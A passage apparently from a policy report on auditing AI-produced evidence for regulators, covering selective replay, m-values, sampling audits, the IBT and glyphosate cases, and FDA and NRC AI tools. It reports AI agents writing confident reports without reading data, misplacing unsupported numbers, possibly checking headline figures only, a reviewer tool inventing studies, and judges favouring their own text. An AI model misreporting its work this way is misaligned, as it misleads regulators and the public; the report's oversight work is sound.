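λ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its result is at least this favourable, divided by the overall probability that it chooses the analysis. The corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If the reported p-value is 0.03 and λ is 2, the corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

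The replays supply the numbers. If the agent chooses the analysis in a share a₁ of favourable subsamples and a share a₀ of unfavourable ones, then

Pr(chosen) = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀.

Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and fresh copies of the agent choose the analysis in 40 of 100 favourable subsamples and 19 of 100 unfavourable ones. The overall probability of choosing it is 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.19, or about 0.196, so λ is 0.40/0.196, or about 2. If the agent never chose the analysis on an unfavourable subsample, λ would be 1/0.03 and the corrected p-value would be 1, which is no evidence.

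In the simulated trials with no effects, Luna chose its original analysis again on 10% of favourable subsamples but on only 0.3% of unfavourable ones. Where the researchers could estimate λ, its median was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.03 into 0.57. With 640 replays per dataset, the correction cut the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On the real datasets with sham treatments, it cut the rate from 97% to 5.9%.

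The researchers also checked the method by telling Luna to analyse the immigration data under one of several rules whose effects they could calculate exactly. The first rule was to report a named analysis whatever the result. The second, which they called "client pressure", was to report that analysis if the result was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. On the full data, both rules led to the same analysis with the same p-value, 0.026, so a reader could not have told them apart from the analysis alone. Replay left the p-value unchanged under the first rule but raised it to 0.37 under client pressure, close to the exact answer of 0.35.

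A correction doesn't always overturn a finding. In another test on the immigration data, Luna compared six outcomes and led with the one with "the clearest negative estimate". While working, it had noted that running the other models was not a "result-driven decision". Replay put λ at 2.4, which suggests that the result did influence the choice, but the correction raised the p-value only from 0.012 to 0.030.

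The replay test is more likely to miss a real effect than a test planned in advance. When the simulated programme had a true effect on employment of 6.2 percentage points, the planned test detected it 79% of the time, but the replay test confirmed the agent's finding only 49% of the time. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. An applicant can avoid most of this loss of power by preregistering the analysis, because an agent that must run a fixed analysis has a λ of 1.

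### Comparing the result with other possible analyses

Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the m-value, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. They run many agents on the same question with opposing and neutral beliefs, keep every analysis that passes a check for major errors, and see where the reported result falls among them:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

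Suppose the agents produce 1,000 acceptable analyses of a drug's benefit, and 15 of them show a benefit at least as large as the company reported. The m-value is 2 × 15/1,000, or 0.03, so the company's result is unusually favourable compared with what other analysts might have reported from the same data.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly negative, highly significant effect to a significant positive one. They then compared 897 analyses by human researchers with this distribution. If the human analyses had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One of these had an estimate more than 12 standard errors below zero. Its p-value would be practically zero, which makes the result look certain, but its m-value of 0.03 means that few other reasonable analyses agreed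 with it.

A low m-value is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove manipulation. The unusual analysis may be the best one, for instance if it is the only one that adjusts properly for how ill the patients were. A high m-value doesn't prove an effect either, because a wrong result will look typical if most of the agents make the same mistake.

The answer also depends on which agents are used for the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with more extreme beliefs would make an extreme result look ordinary. The regulator should therefore choose the agents and their prompts, or at least approve them before seeing the company's result. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison with a different agent and model, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses, which is reassuring for this one question.

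The two tests can disagree because they measure different things. Luna's immigration result had a λ of 2.4 and an m-value of 0.23. Many other analyses gave results at least as negative, so the finding was not unusual, but Luna was still more likely to report it because it was significant. A reviewer who cares about false positives should give more weight to replay. The m-value is more useful for judging whether a conclusion depends on one debatable choice.

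### What the applicant must hand over

Both tests need data and records that applicants don't always submit.

| | Selective replay | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The exact model version, software and settings | Any capable agents, preferably from more than one company |
| Prompt | The exact wording, plus every file the agent could read | The research question and a description of the data |
| Data | The full dataset as the agent received it | The full dataset |
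| Original analysis | The program, with the population, outcome and hypothesis it tested | The reported estimate or test statistic |
| Logs | Every session, to show that nobody changed the prompt or chose among runs | Useful for seeing what the applicant tried, but not essential |

As with lodged analysis code, the vendor would have to keep the exact model version available until the review ends. The cost is more manageable. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 640 replays would cost about $1,100, though a long analysis with a more expensive model could cost much more.

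Replay also needs a lot of data. In the earlier example of a trial with 468 patients, a tenth of the data is 47 patients, and an agent might sensibly choose a simpler analysis for so few. The method assumes that the agent favours good results at least about as strongly on the subsamples as on the full data. It also assumes that the units are independent. If patients in the same hospital resemble one another, the subsamples must keep or drop whole hospitals, so a study at 12 hospitals may not provide varied enough subsamples. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series and spatial data from the method.

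Another problem with a broad prompt is that the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no replay on either kind of subsample matched the original, so the researchers could not estimate λ and treated the findings as not significant. A regulator should do the same, since an applicant could otherwise escape the correction by making its prompt vaguer.

Finally, the agent has to describe truthfully which analysis it ran, and someone has to judge whether two descriptions match. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest that a stronger model check the matches when a weaker one did the analysis. Replay can't detect a programming error or invented data. Bertran and colleagues saw this risk in early runs, when a faulty setup kept some agents from opening the data files and those agents wrote confident reports anyway.

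### When a person chose among the runs

The most serious weakness of selective replay is that it can rerun the agent but not the person using it. Suppose an applicant writes ten prompts, each leading the agent to a different fixed analysis, and submits only the result with the smallest p-value, 0.03. The regulator replays the winning prompt. The agent chooses the same analysis every time, so λ is 1 and the p-value stays at 0.03. But if the ten analyses are independent and the product does nothing, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.03 or less is

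1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%.

Replay correctly shows that the agent didn't select its analysis by result, but it doesn't detect that the applicant did. The same thing happens if someone reads the first report, tells the agent to try again without the patients from one hospital, and submits the second report with a prompt that includes the exclusion from the start. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a prompt that nobody chose or revised based on the data.

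If the applicant followed a simple rule, such as always taking the smallest of ten p-values, the regulator could rerun all ten prompts on each subsample and apply the same rule. This requires the applicant to disclose all ten honestly. Most human choices also don't follow such a simple rule, and the person may not remember exactly why one version seemed better.

The m-value is less vulnerable here because an extreme result stays extreme whether an agent or a manager selected it. But a manager who picks the best of ten ordinary analyses may get one that is favourable without being extreme. On average, the best of ten will rank at about the 91st percentile, which gives an m-value of about 0.18 and would hardly attract attention.

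The session logs are therefore more useful than either calculation for finding human selection. Meta now audits completed sessions for requests or proposals to search across measures or time periods for a significant result, to exclude data after seeing it, or to extend an experiment after its results are known. A regulator could ask for the same audit of every session that used the submitted data, and check the number of sessions against the vendor's usage records, as with other run logs.

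## Auditing files too large to read

Session logs help only if somebody reads them, and the logs behind one application can easily be longer than the application. Regulators read only part of what companies sent them even before AI made text easy to produce. The clearest figures are for chemicals, because ECHA publishes how many dossiers it examines in depth.

### How much ECHA checks

In 2025, ECHA made 214 compliance checks, which test whether a dossier contains the data the law requires. They covered almost 1,200 registrations, since companies that sell the same substance usually register it together. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) puts the total checked since 2009 at 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of those submitted. That means companies have submitted about 68,500 (16,100/0.235), and the agency checked just under 2% of them in 2025.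 It checked more in each of the previous two years, with over 1,750 registrations in 2023 (JD Supra) and almost 2,000 in 2024 (National Law Review).

At the 2025 rate, a randomly chosen dossier has about a 16% chance of being checked within ten years. The number of unexamined dossiers may be falling more slowly than this rate implies. The running total of checked dossiers rose by only about 600 in 2025, half the number of registrations that ECHA checked that year. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but the agency probably also rechecked some dossiers. ECHA has still met its legal target, which is 20% of dossiers according to JD Supra.

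Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that the 214 checks led to 208 requests for more data. ECHA looks for dossiers that probably have gaps, so these figures don't show that nearly all dossiers are deficient. For example, it checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to file alone, and found almost all of them non-compliant, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*.

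Suppose 10% of the 68,500 registrations are seriously deficient. An agency that was good at spotting them could fill all 1,200 audit places with deficient registrations and report a failure rate of 100%. It would report the same rate if half of all registrations were deficient. Targeting suspect registrations is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many of the rest are deficient. ECHA could estimate the overall share by reserving 100 of the 1,200 places for registrations chosen at random. If 30 of those failed, the true share would probably be between 21% and 40%.

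### How large a sample to draw

Random sampling also works inside a single file. Say a file contains thousands of items that someone could check, such as the numbers in its tables, and a share f of them are wrong. As with the underfilled vials of Drug B, the chance that a random sample of n items includes at least one fault is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 2% of the items are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including a fault. For a low fault rate f, the sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/f.

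| Share of items that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The length of a file hardly affects how many items reviewers need to check. If 2% of the items are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong item when the file has 1,000 items, and a 95% chance when it has a million. A small team can therefore test the general accuracy of a file that nobody could read in full.

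A clean sample supports only a limited conclusion, though. If a reviewer checks 150 items and finds no fault, the share of wrong items is probably below 2%. In a file of 10,000 items, almost 200 could still be wrong.

Sampling is very unlikely to find a single error unless the sample is most of the file. If one item in a file of 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to check 9,500 items for a 95% chance. The reviewer can accept the risk of missing a typing error in an appendix, but not an error in the count of deaths among treated patients. The reviewer should therefore check every claim the approval depends on and sample the rest.

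Padding also makes a sample less likely to catch errors. If 20 of the 1,000 numbers in a file are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the applicant adds 9,000 correct but trivial numbers, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and that chance falls to 26%. This can happen even if the applicant doesn't intend it. The reviewer can avoid the problem by sampling only from the parts of the file that matter to the decision.

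Faults also tend to cluster. Suppose a file contains 50 study reports of equal length, and a laboratory invented one entire report. A reviewer who picks 15 reports at random and checks ten numbers in each has a 30% chance of opening the invented one. If the reviewer instead draws 150 numbers at random from across the whole file, the chance that at least one comes from the invented report is 95%. The regulator should draw the sample only after the applicant has locked the file, because otherwise the applicant could clean up the chosen items.

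To find what the applicant left out, the reviewer has to draw entries from the laboratory's archive, the run log or a register such as EFSA's database of notified studies, and then look for them in the file. Sampling the file itself can only turn up material the applicant included.

### Tracing a number to its source

The formula assumes that a reviewer who checks a wrong number will recognise that it is wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this is harder than it sounds. The study traced numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. The papers came from a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and the organisers kept the agents' working files.

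Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and most of the rest were settings. The agents' files supported 158 of the results. Of the 53 unsupported results, six were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, so these counts don't give an overall error rate for the papers. After adjusting for the sampling, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers had this kind of mismatch.

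The same mistakes could easily occur in a trial report:

| Mistake | Example from an AI-written paper | What it might look like in a trial report (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation given as a model's error | A standard deviation given as the average improvement |
| Wrong group | The comparison method's score given for the new method | The placebo group's dropout rate given for the drug group |
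| Wrong summary | One run's result given as the average of three | One hospital's result given as the whole trial's |
| Unrelated number | A running time of 1.57 seconds given as a cost multiplier | A dose in milligrams given as a change in symptoms |

In the study, a simple search of the applicant's output for each number accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A reviewer who relied on this search to check 150 numbers sampled from a file in which 2% are wrong would find a fault only 14 to 32% of the time, instead of 95%.

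To trace a number properly, the reviewer must establish what it describes. Suppose a trial report gives an average improvement of 4.2 points at week 8. The reviewer finds the output table behind the sentence and checks that it covers the right trial, treatment group, week and set of patients, and that 4.2 is the average rather than another statistic. The reviewer then reruns the analysis program on the submitted data, and finally compares a few patients' scores in the dataset with the clinic's own records. Only this last step can reveal that someone changed or invented the data before the analysis began.

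Software can do some of this work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that searches the result files for a claimed number and compares the words around the claim with the labels on each match. It then repeats the search with slightly different, false numbers. It certifies a claim only if the match is good enough and the false numbers all score worse. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were right. But most of the numbers it couldn't certify were right too, so when it fails to certify a number, a regulator should have a person check it and never treat the failure as evidence of misconduct.

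An AI model given the same evidence recognised far more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. The two methods work better together. In the part of the sample reserved for comparing them, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correct.

One agent's results also show why a reviewer needs to check a random sample as well as the main claims. Claude Opus 5.5 did well when an AI judge examined a few headline numbers in each paper, but the program could certify only 14% of all its numbers, compared with 76% for the best OpenAI agent. The researchers read some of the uncertified numbers and found that some were correct but in crowded sentences, while others appeared in no file. The agent may have been more careful with its headline numbers than with the rest, though the researchers consider this only a hypothesis. It is plausible, and a company's staff might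 well work the same way.

These agents wrote up computer experiments with no human editor, so we can't apply the figures to approval files. Trial reports use standard tables, and several people normally review them, which should make misplaced numbers rarer.

### Information capture

Tracing takes time, and the applicant largely decides how much there is to trace. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses "information capture" to mean the control a party gains over a regulator's decisions by supplying more information than the regulator or outside critics can process. In older accounts of capture, companies win officials over with favours or the promise of a job, but information capture can happen even when officials are honest and determined to resist, and even when the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

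Wagner attributes the problem to companies not having to pay for the time US agencies spend reading their comments. Most writers have a reason to be brief because they want people to read them, and courts limit the length of appeal briefs. But comments to an agency have no page limit, and the law requires the agency to consider all of them. Companies also fear that a court will later refuse to hear an argument they didn't raise with the agency, so they raise every argument they can.

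Very large files hurt outside critics first. A campaign group with two scientists can't keep up with thousands of technical pages, and donors won't pay for a dispute they can't understand. Once the group drops out, nobody is left to tell the agency which of the company's points are weak. The agency then hears only the company's side, in great detail, and knows that the company can afford to sue.

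Wagner wrote mainly about the US Environmental Protection Agency's pollution rules, where outsiders comment on a rule that the agency drafts. The argument is weaker for product approval in that regulators ask for much of the bulk in an approval file, and patient-level data from a pivotal trial are hardly excess. But the problem could also be worse there, because approval often involves only the manufacturer and the agency, so there may be no outside critics to begin with. The argument applies best to material that applicants add by choice, such as extra simulations, literature reviews and long answers to a reviewer's short questions.

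### What cheap writing has changed so far

The cost of paying writers used to limit this volume. The 208-page reactor draft, produced in about a day, suggests that this limit is weakening. The best evidence of what happens next comes from scientific journals.

NHANES is a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download its data. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES data to link one factor with one health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

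Many of the findings were weak. In 28 of the papers, the researchers linked depression to a single factor, such as vitamin C intake or poor dental health, and reported a significant result without accounting for the tests others had run. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests, 15 of the results were no longer significant. Authors also used only some of the survey years without saying why. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, only four used all the years available.

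The surge has since spread to other data. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) identified nine health datasets with signs of exploitation by paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers. Papers using these datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the earlier trend predicted. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) notes that similar manuscripts are overwhelming some journals' processes. One of the nine datasets is FAERS, FDA's own database of side-effect reports. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (September 2025) reported that one journal had stopped accepting papers based on such databases.

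AI probably contributed a lot to the surge, because it removes most of the work of writing up a result once a program has found it. The timing also fits the spread of chatbots. But this doesn't prove that AI caused the surge, because free software for extracting NHANES data also became available, and paper mills had their own reasons to expand.

The evidence that approval files will grow in the same way is much weaker. An author gains from each extra paper, but a drug company needs only one approval, and every extra page gives a reviewer more to question. A trial also costs far more than the report on it, so making reports cheaper to write doesn't lead to more trials. Growth is more plausible where the evidence is mostly text and computation. A chemical company could write a read-across argument for every hazard in an afternoon, and a reactor developer could answer one question with 300 pages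 of new simulations. Regulators could show whether files are growing by publishing the length of each file they receive and the staff hours it takes to review.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Faked evidence got past regulators on a large scale long before AI. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, tested chemicals on animals for companies that needed safety data. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies and more than a third of all tests in private US laboratories. Rosner and Markowitz (2023) use company documents that emerged in lawsuits to tell IBT's story in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*. Both have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, but the documents and court records support the main facts.

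Staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. An assistant later testified that when the laboratory had no body weights for the animals, his supervisor made them up "out of his head". The finished reports looked rigorous, and regulators relied on them.

FDA discovered the problem in 1976 when, according to Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005), inspectors on a routine visit noticed that the raw data didn't match the reports. EPA then ordered an audit of all IBT's pesticide studies. The auditors found some of the original studies of the weedkiller Roundup invalid, and Monsanto says it repeated them all. Other companies' products also needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983, a court convicted three former IBT officials (EPA 1983).

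The scandal helped produce the good laboratory practice rules. FDA proposed its version in 1976 and put it into effect in June 1979, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany*. EPA followed in November 1983 with standards for managing laboratories and animals, documenting tests and handling data. The rules require laboratories to keep the records behind their reports, which makes tracing possible, but someone still has to inspect those records. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014), an audit by Congress's watchdog, concluded that EPA's inspection programme needed improvement.

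Tracing worked at IBT partly because the invented weights had no records behind them. A forger could now use AI to fill that gap with plausible notebook pages, so auditors should rely more on records that somebody else made or that an instrument stored automatically at the time. For instance, an animal supplier's invoices would show whether a laboratory bought more rats than it reported.

In 1975, IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that described one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed. Tracing numbers would have missed this edit, because it changed the conclusion but none of the numbers. A reviewer also has to compare the wording of the main conclusions with the results, and earlier drafts can show who changed the wording.

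One laboratory's failure also damaged many companies' files at once. A failure in an AI tool that drafts reports for dozens of applicants could do the same, so a regulator that finds a systematic fault in one file should look for it in others from the same tool.

### The glyphosate review

People who can't read every study rely on summaries, and they trust a summary more if its author seems independent. In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup. It concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under expected conditions of use. The named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. Other researchers cited the review more than 600 times, and government safety assessments cited it too.

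In 2017, a lawsuit revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it and outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety this way. The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, after two academics complained. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the editor hadn't known about the email until then. In retracting the review, he cited the apparent role of Monsanto staff as unnamed co-authors and the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed.

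The retraction remains disputed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review properly acknowledged the company's help by thanking Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions". Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the journal should reverse the retraction. Borgert, who has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer, told Undark in *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that EFSA had looked into it and found its own assessment unaffected, because later research had reached similar results. EPA says its forthcoming assessment won't rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

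Borgert is right that ghostwriting doesn't make a conclusion false, and the retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous. But most readers would not have learned from the thanks in the acknowledgements that Monsanto might have written much of the text. A regulator who counted the review as an independent opinion would have counted Monsanto's own studies twice. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (June 2026) reported that a publisher was examining two more papers, whose authors deny any ghostwriting.

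A reviewer can avoid overcounting the evidence by counting the original studies behind the supportive reviews instead of the reviews themselves. If five reviews all rest on the same two experiments, they provide two pieces of evidence. This matters more now that a company can have an AI system write five differently worded reviews in a day for outside experts to sign.

### Making excess expensive

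A length limit is the simplest remedy, and Wagner recommends one for comments on proposed rules. One trade association told a researcher that its comments on an EPA rule filled a foot and a half of shelf, but that it cut them to 100 pages when it challenged the rule in an appeals court. It admitted that many of the points it dropped had been "whining". For approval files, a limit makes sense for the argument but not for the data, because an applicant short of space would drop unfavourable results first, and reviewers need the full dataset to rerun the analysis.

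An index of the claims that the approval depends on would make a large file easier to audit. For each claim, the applicant would list the exact number, the study and patients it describes, the program and data that produced it, and the person who checked it. Suppose a file of 10,000 items contains 200 such claims, and tracing each item takes half an hour. Checking all 200 claims would take 100 hours, and checking a random sample of 150 other items would take another 75, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole file. The index would also give a critic with little money a place to start.

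The applicant would be tempted to leave its weakest claims off the list. A regulator could discourage this by refusing to count unlisted claims in favour of approval. That rule wouldn't discourage an applicant from leaving out harms, so the reviewer should add any serious harm found in the data that the applicant didn't list.

Fees that rise with volume would make applicants pay for the reading they cause. FDA's application fee for a drug doesn't depend on the number of pages, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills reactor developers for its staff's hours. Hourly billing is better than a charge per page, which would punish a company for reporting every side effect in full. But even a large review bill is small compared with the revenue from a successful drug, so fees would mostly restrain small companies, which are less likely to flood a regulator.

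Regulators can also refuse to begin a review, as FDA already does with drug applications that are too incomplete to assess. The journal's ban on a whole category of papers is a cruder version of this, and it also shuts out good research on side effects. A regulator could set a narrower test and return any file whose index is missing or whose links don't lead to the stated data. Software could apply that test in minutes, and an honest applicant could easily pass it.

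The most useful remedy is to penalize faults found in the random sample, because this gives the applicant a reason to check everything before filing. Suppose a careful applicant has 1 wrong number in every 1,000 and a careless one has 20. If a regulator checks 150 items and returns the file after a single fault, it will return 95% of careless files but also 14% of careful ones. If it requires two faults, it will return only 80% of careless files and 1% of careful ones. With a sample of 300 and the same two-fault rule, it will return 98% of careless files and 4% of careful ones, which is worth the extra 75 hours of staff time.

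A suitable penalty would be to make the applicant recheck the whole file at its own expense, go to the back of the queue, and then face a fresh sample. If a drug's patent is running out, a few months' delay could cost the applicant far more than any likely fee. Deliberately inventing evidence calls for a stronger deterrent, such as the criminal prosecution that IBT's officials faced.

Wagner also proposes bringing back the missing critic by letting the maker of a safer chemical ask EPA to regulate a competitor's product more strictly. The two companies would argue the facts at a hearing. A competitor has the expertise to find weak claims in a long file and a commercial reason to look for them. But it would also exaggerate, and it could do little without access to data that companies treat as trade secrets. The idea suits chemicals with close substitutes better than the first drug for a rare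 disease, which may have no competitor.

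## Using AI to review AI-produced evidence

A regulator can't hire enough people to trace every number in a long file, but a language model can read it all overnight. The US drug and nuclear regulators have both given their staff AI tools that can read applications. Neither agency has published a test of how many faults its tool misses, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust a clean result.

### FDA's Elsa

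FDA announced in May 2025 that it had finished a pilot of generative AI with its scientific reviewers. The commissioner, Marty Makary, told every FDA centre to start using it immediately (Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato, *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans*, 2025). FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its staff, on 2 June. Its first uses included summarising side-effect reports, comparing labels, reviewing trial protocols and choosing sites to inspect (Athni, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, 2026). By late June, around 6,000 staff were using Elsa each week (RAPS, *FDA*, 2025).

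Some staff found Elsa accurate and helpful from the start, while others got wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). In July 2025, three current and former employees told CNN that Elsa made up studies or misrepresented real ones. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* quotes one of them: "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Elsa also gave wrong answers when staff asked how many drugs of a certain class FDA had approved for children.

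Makary replied that he hadn't heard those concerns and that staff could choose whether to use Elsa, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. He accepted that Elsa, like any language model, could make things up. An FDA spokesman said CNN had relied on disgruntled former employees and on people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked the spokesman what CNN had got wrong but received no answer.

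FDA's chief AI officer had told RAPS a month earlier that Elsa can't invent material when it has to cite documents from a library. Required citations make an invented study easy to catch, but they give less protection against a real document that doesn't support the sentence citing it, like the guidance on other reactors that led to errors in the AGN-201M draft.

These reports are anecdotes about the first version, and FDA has changed the tool a great deal since. Athni notes that the agency has replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. Elsa 4.0, which FDA released in May 2026, can search large document collections, analyse data, draw charts and run agents that staff set up. FDA is also connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources, so staff no longer need to upload each document.

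FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. The tool would save them little reading if they checked everything in full, so they probably check some results more closely than others.

The few performance figures officials have given concern office work. Turow, a lawyer at the firm Skadden, writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that AI-assisted redaction of confidential information was 98% accurate. Officials also said AI had made the handling of public records requests 85% more efficient (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). A drug reviewer can't learn from either figure whether Elsa would notice a missing patient. FDA has a framework called REN Bench for testing language models against its own data, but hasn't published results from it.

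### The nuclear regulator's pilots

NRC launched its chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model and answers from the agency's own documents instead of the web. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists only four uses of AI, two of them deployed. The agency's chief data officer told FedScoop that these entries cover many separate uses, most of which were still pilots in March 2026.

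The most detailed account is Nakanishi's presentation, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. A power uprate lets an existing reactor run at higher power, and the review covers about 120 technical areas. Project managers use SimplifAI to summarise the plant and check that the application contains the required elements. Staff are also testing it on technical reviews, where it compares an application with earlier ones and with questions the agency has asked before.

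Another prompt has the tool sort each section of an application into one of three bins under NRC's "graded approach", which matches the depth of review to the section. This use needs the most care. If the tool wrongly reports that a section is missing, an engineer will soon notice the error. But if it puts a dangerous design change in the bin for light review, fewer people will look at that section and the mistake may never be found.

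Flanders, in *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, extends the list to licence renewals and repeat applications for advanced reactors. Flanders promises performance indicators but doesn't yet set any. NRC also planned to pilot AI agents in 2026. Graham reported an official's statement that AI has cut months off reviews, but that statement doesn't establish whether the faster reviews found as many problems.

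### Tasks with and without an answer key

It is possible to test an AI reviewer only where someone can establish the right answer.

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the file contain every required section? | The regulation's list |
| Does a number in the text match the table? | The table |
| Does the code produce the reported result? | A rerun |
| Does a cited study report what the file claims? | The study |
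| Does it matter that the applicant left out a study? | Expert judgment |
| Does the trial's main outcome mean anything to patients? | Expert judgment |

For the first four questions, ordinary software is often better than a language model. A short program can compare the patient lists in two datasets and will give the same answer each time. A language model is more useful for turning a sentence into a claim that a program can check. An agent can also get an applicant's old code to run, but it should record every change it makes, because a fix that drops patients with missing scores would alter the analysis.

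Steven Musser, a senior FDA food official, gave the example of an AI tool that reports 100 papers finding a substance dangerous and three finding it safe, without considering which studies were well designed. An applicant could exploit such a tool by adding papers, which AI has made easy to write. Turow adds that answers can change from one query to the next.

Past decisions can only partly show whether an AI reviewer is right. If SimplifAI raises the same questions that NRC engineers raised about earlier reactors, it has reproduced their habits, including any bad ones. Nakanishi notes that staff are reconsidering which of those questions are still necessary. A new design's worst fault may also be something nobody has asked about before.

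An AI reviewer's approval does not settle a disputed analysis. Miao and colleagues found that their AI reviewer passed 86% of analyses with conflicting conclusions. AI can help with questions of judgment by listing the omitted studies and giving the arguments for and against including each, but a person has to decide.

### Faults that two reviewers both miss

Two reviewers, like two toxicity models, can make the same errors. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the pair misses 4% when their misses are independent, but 12% when the second misses 60% of the faults the first missed.

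When the reviewers' miss rates, p₁ and p₂, differ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses (0.5 in the example with 12%). It follows that a more accurate second reviewer can be worth having even if it makes more similar mistakes. If the first reviewer misses 20%, a second that also misses 20% with a correlation of 0.3 leaves 8.8% of faults undetected. One that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.4 leaves 6.8%.

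Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. On average, both models in a pair accepted about 13% of the false claims. The researchers also read the models' judgments from their internal activity and compared pairs from the same developer's family with mixed pairs. Mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%. Mixed pairs did slightly worse when the researchers read the internal activity another way.

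Other tests have also found a lot of overlap in models' errors. The 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of that is coincidence, since such questions offer few wrong answers. But a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

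*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. None of these experiments used approval files, so it is unknown how correlated models' errors would be when reviewing a drug application. Still, the results are good reason for regulators not to assume that two vendors' models will fail independently.

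An AI reviewer might also be too generous to text from its own family. The evidence is stronger for a model favouring its own text than for one favouring its relatives' text:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, after adjusting for quality.
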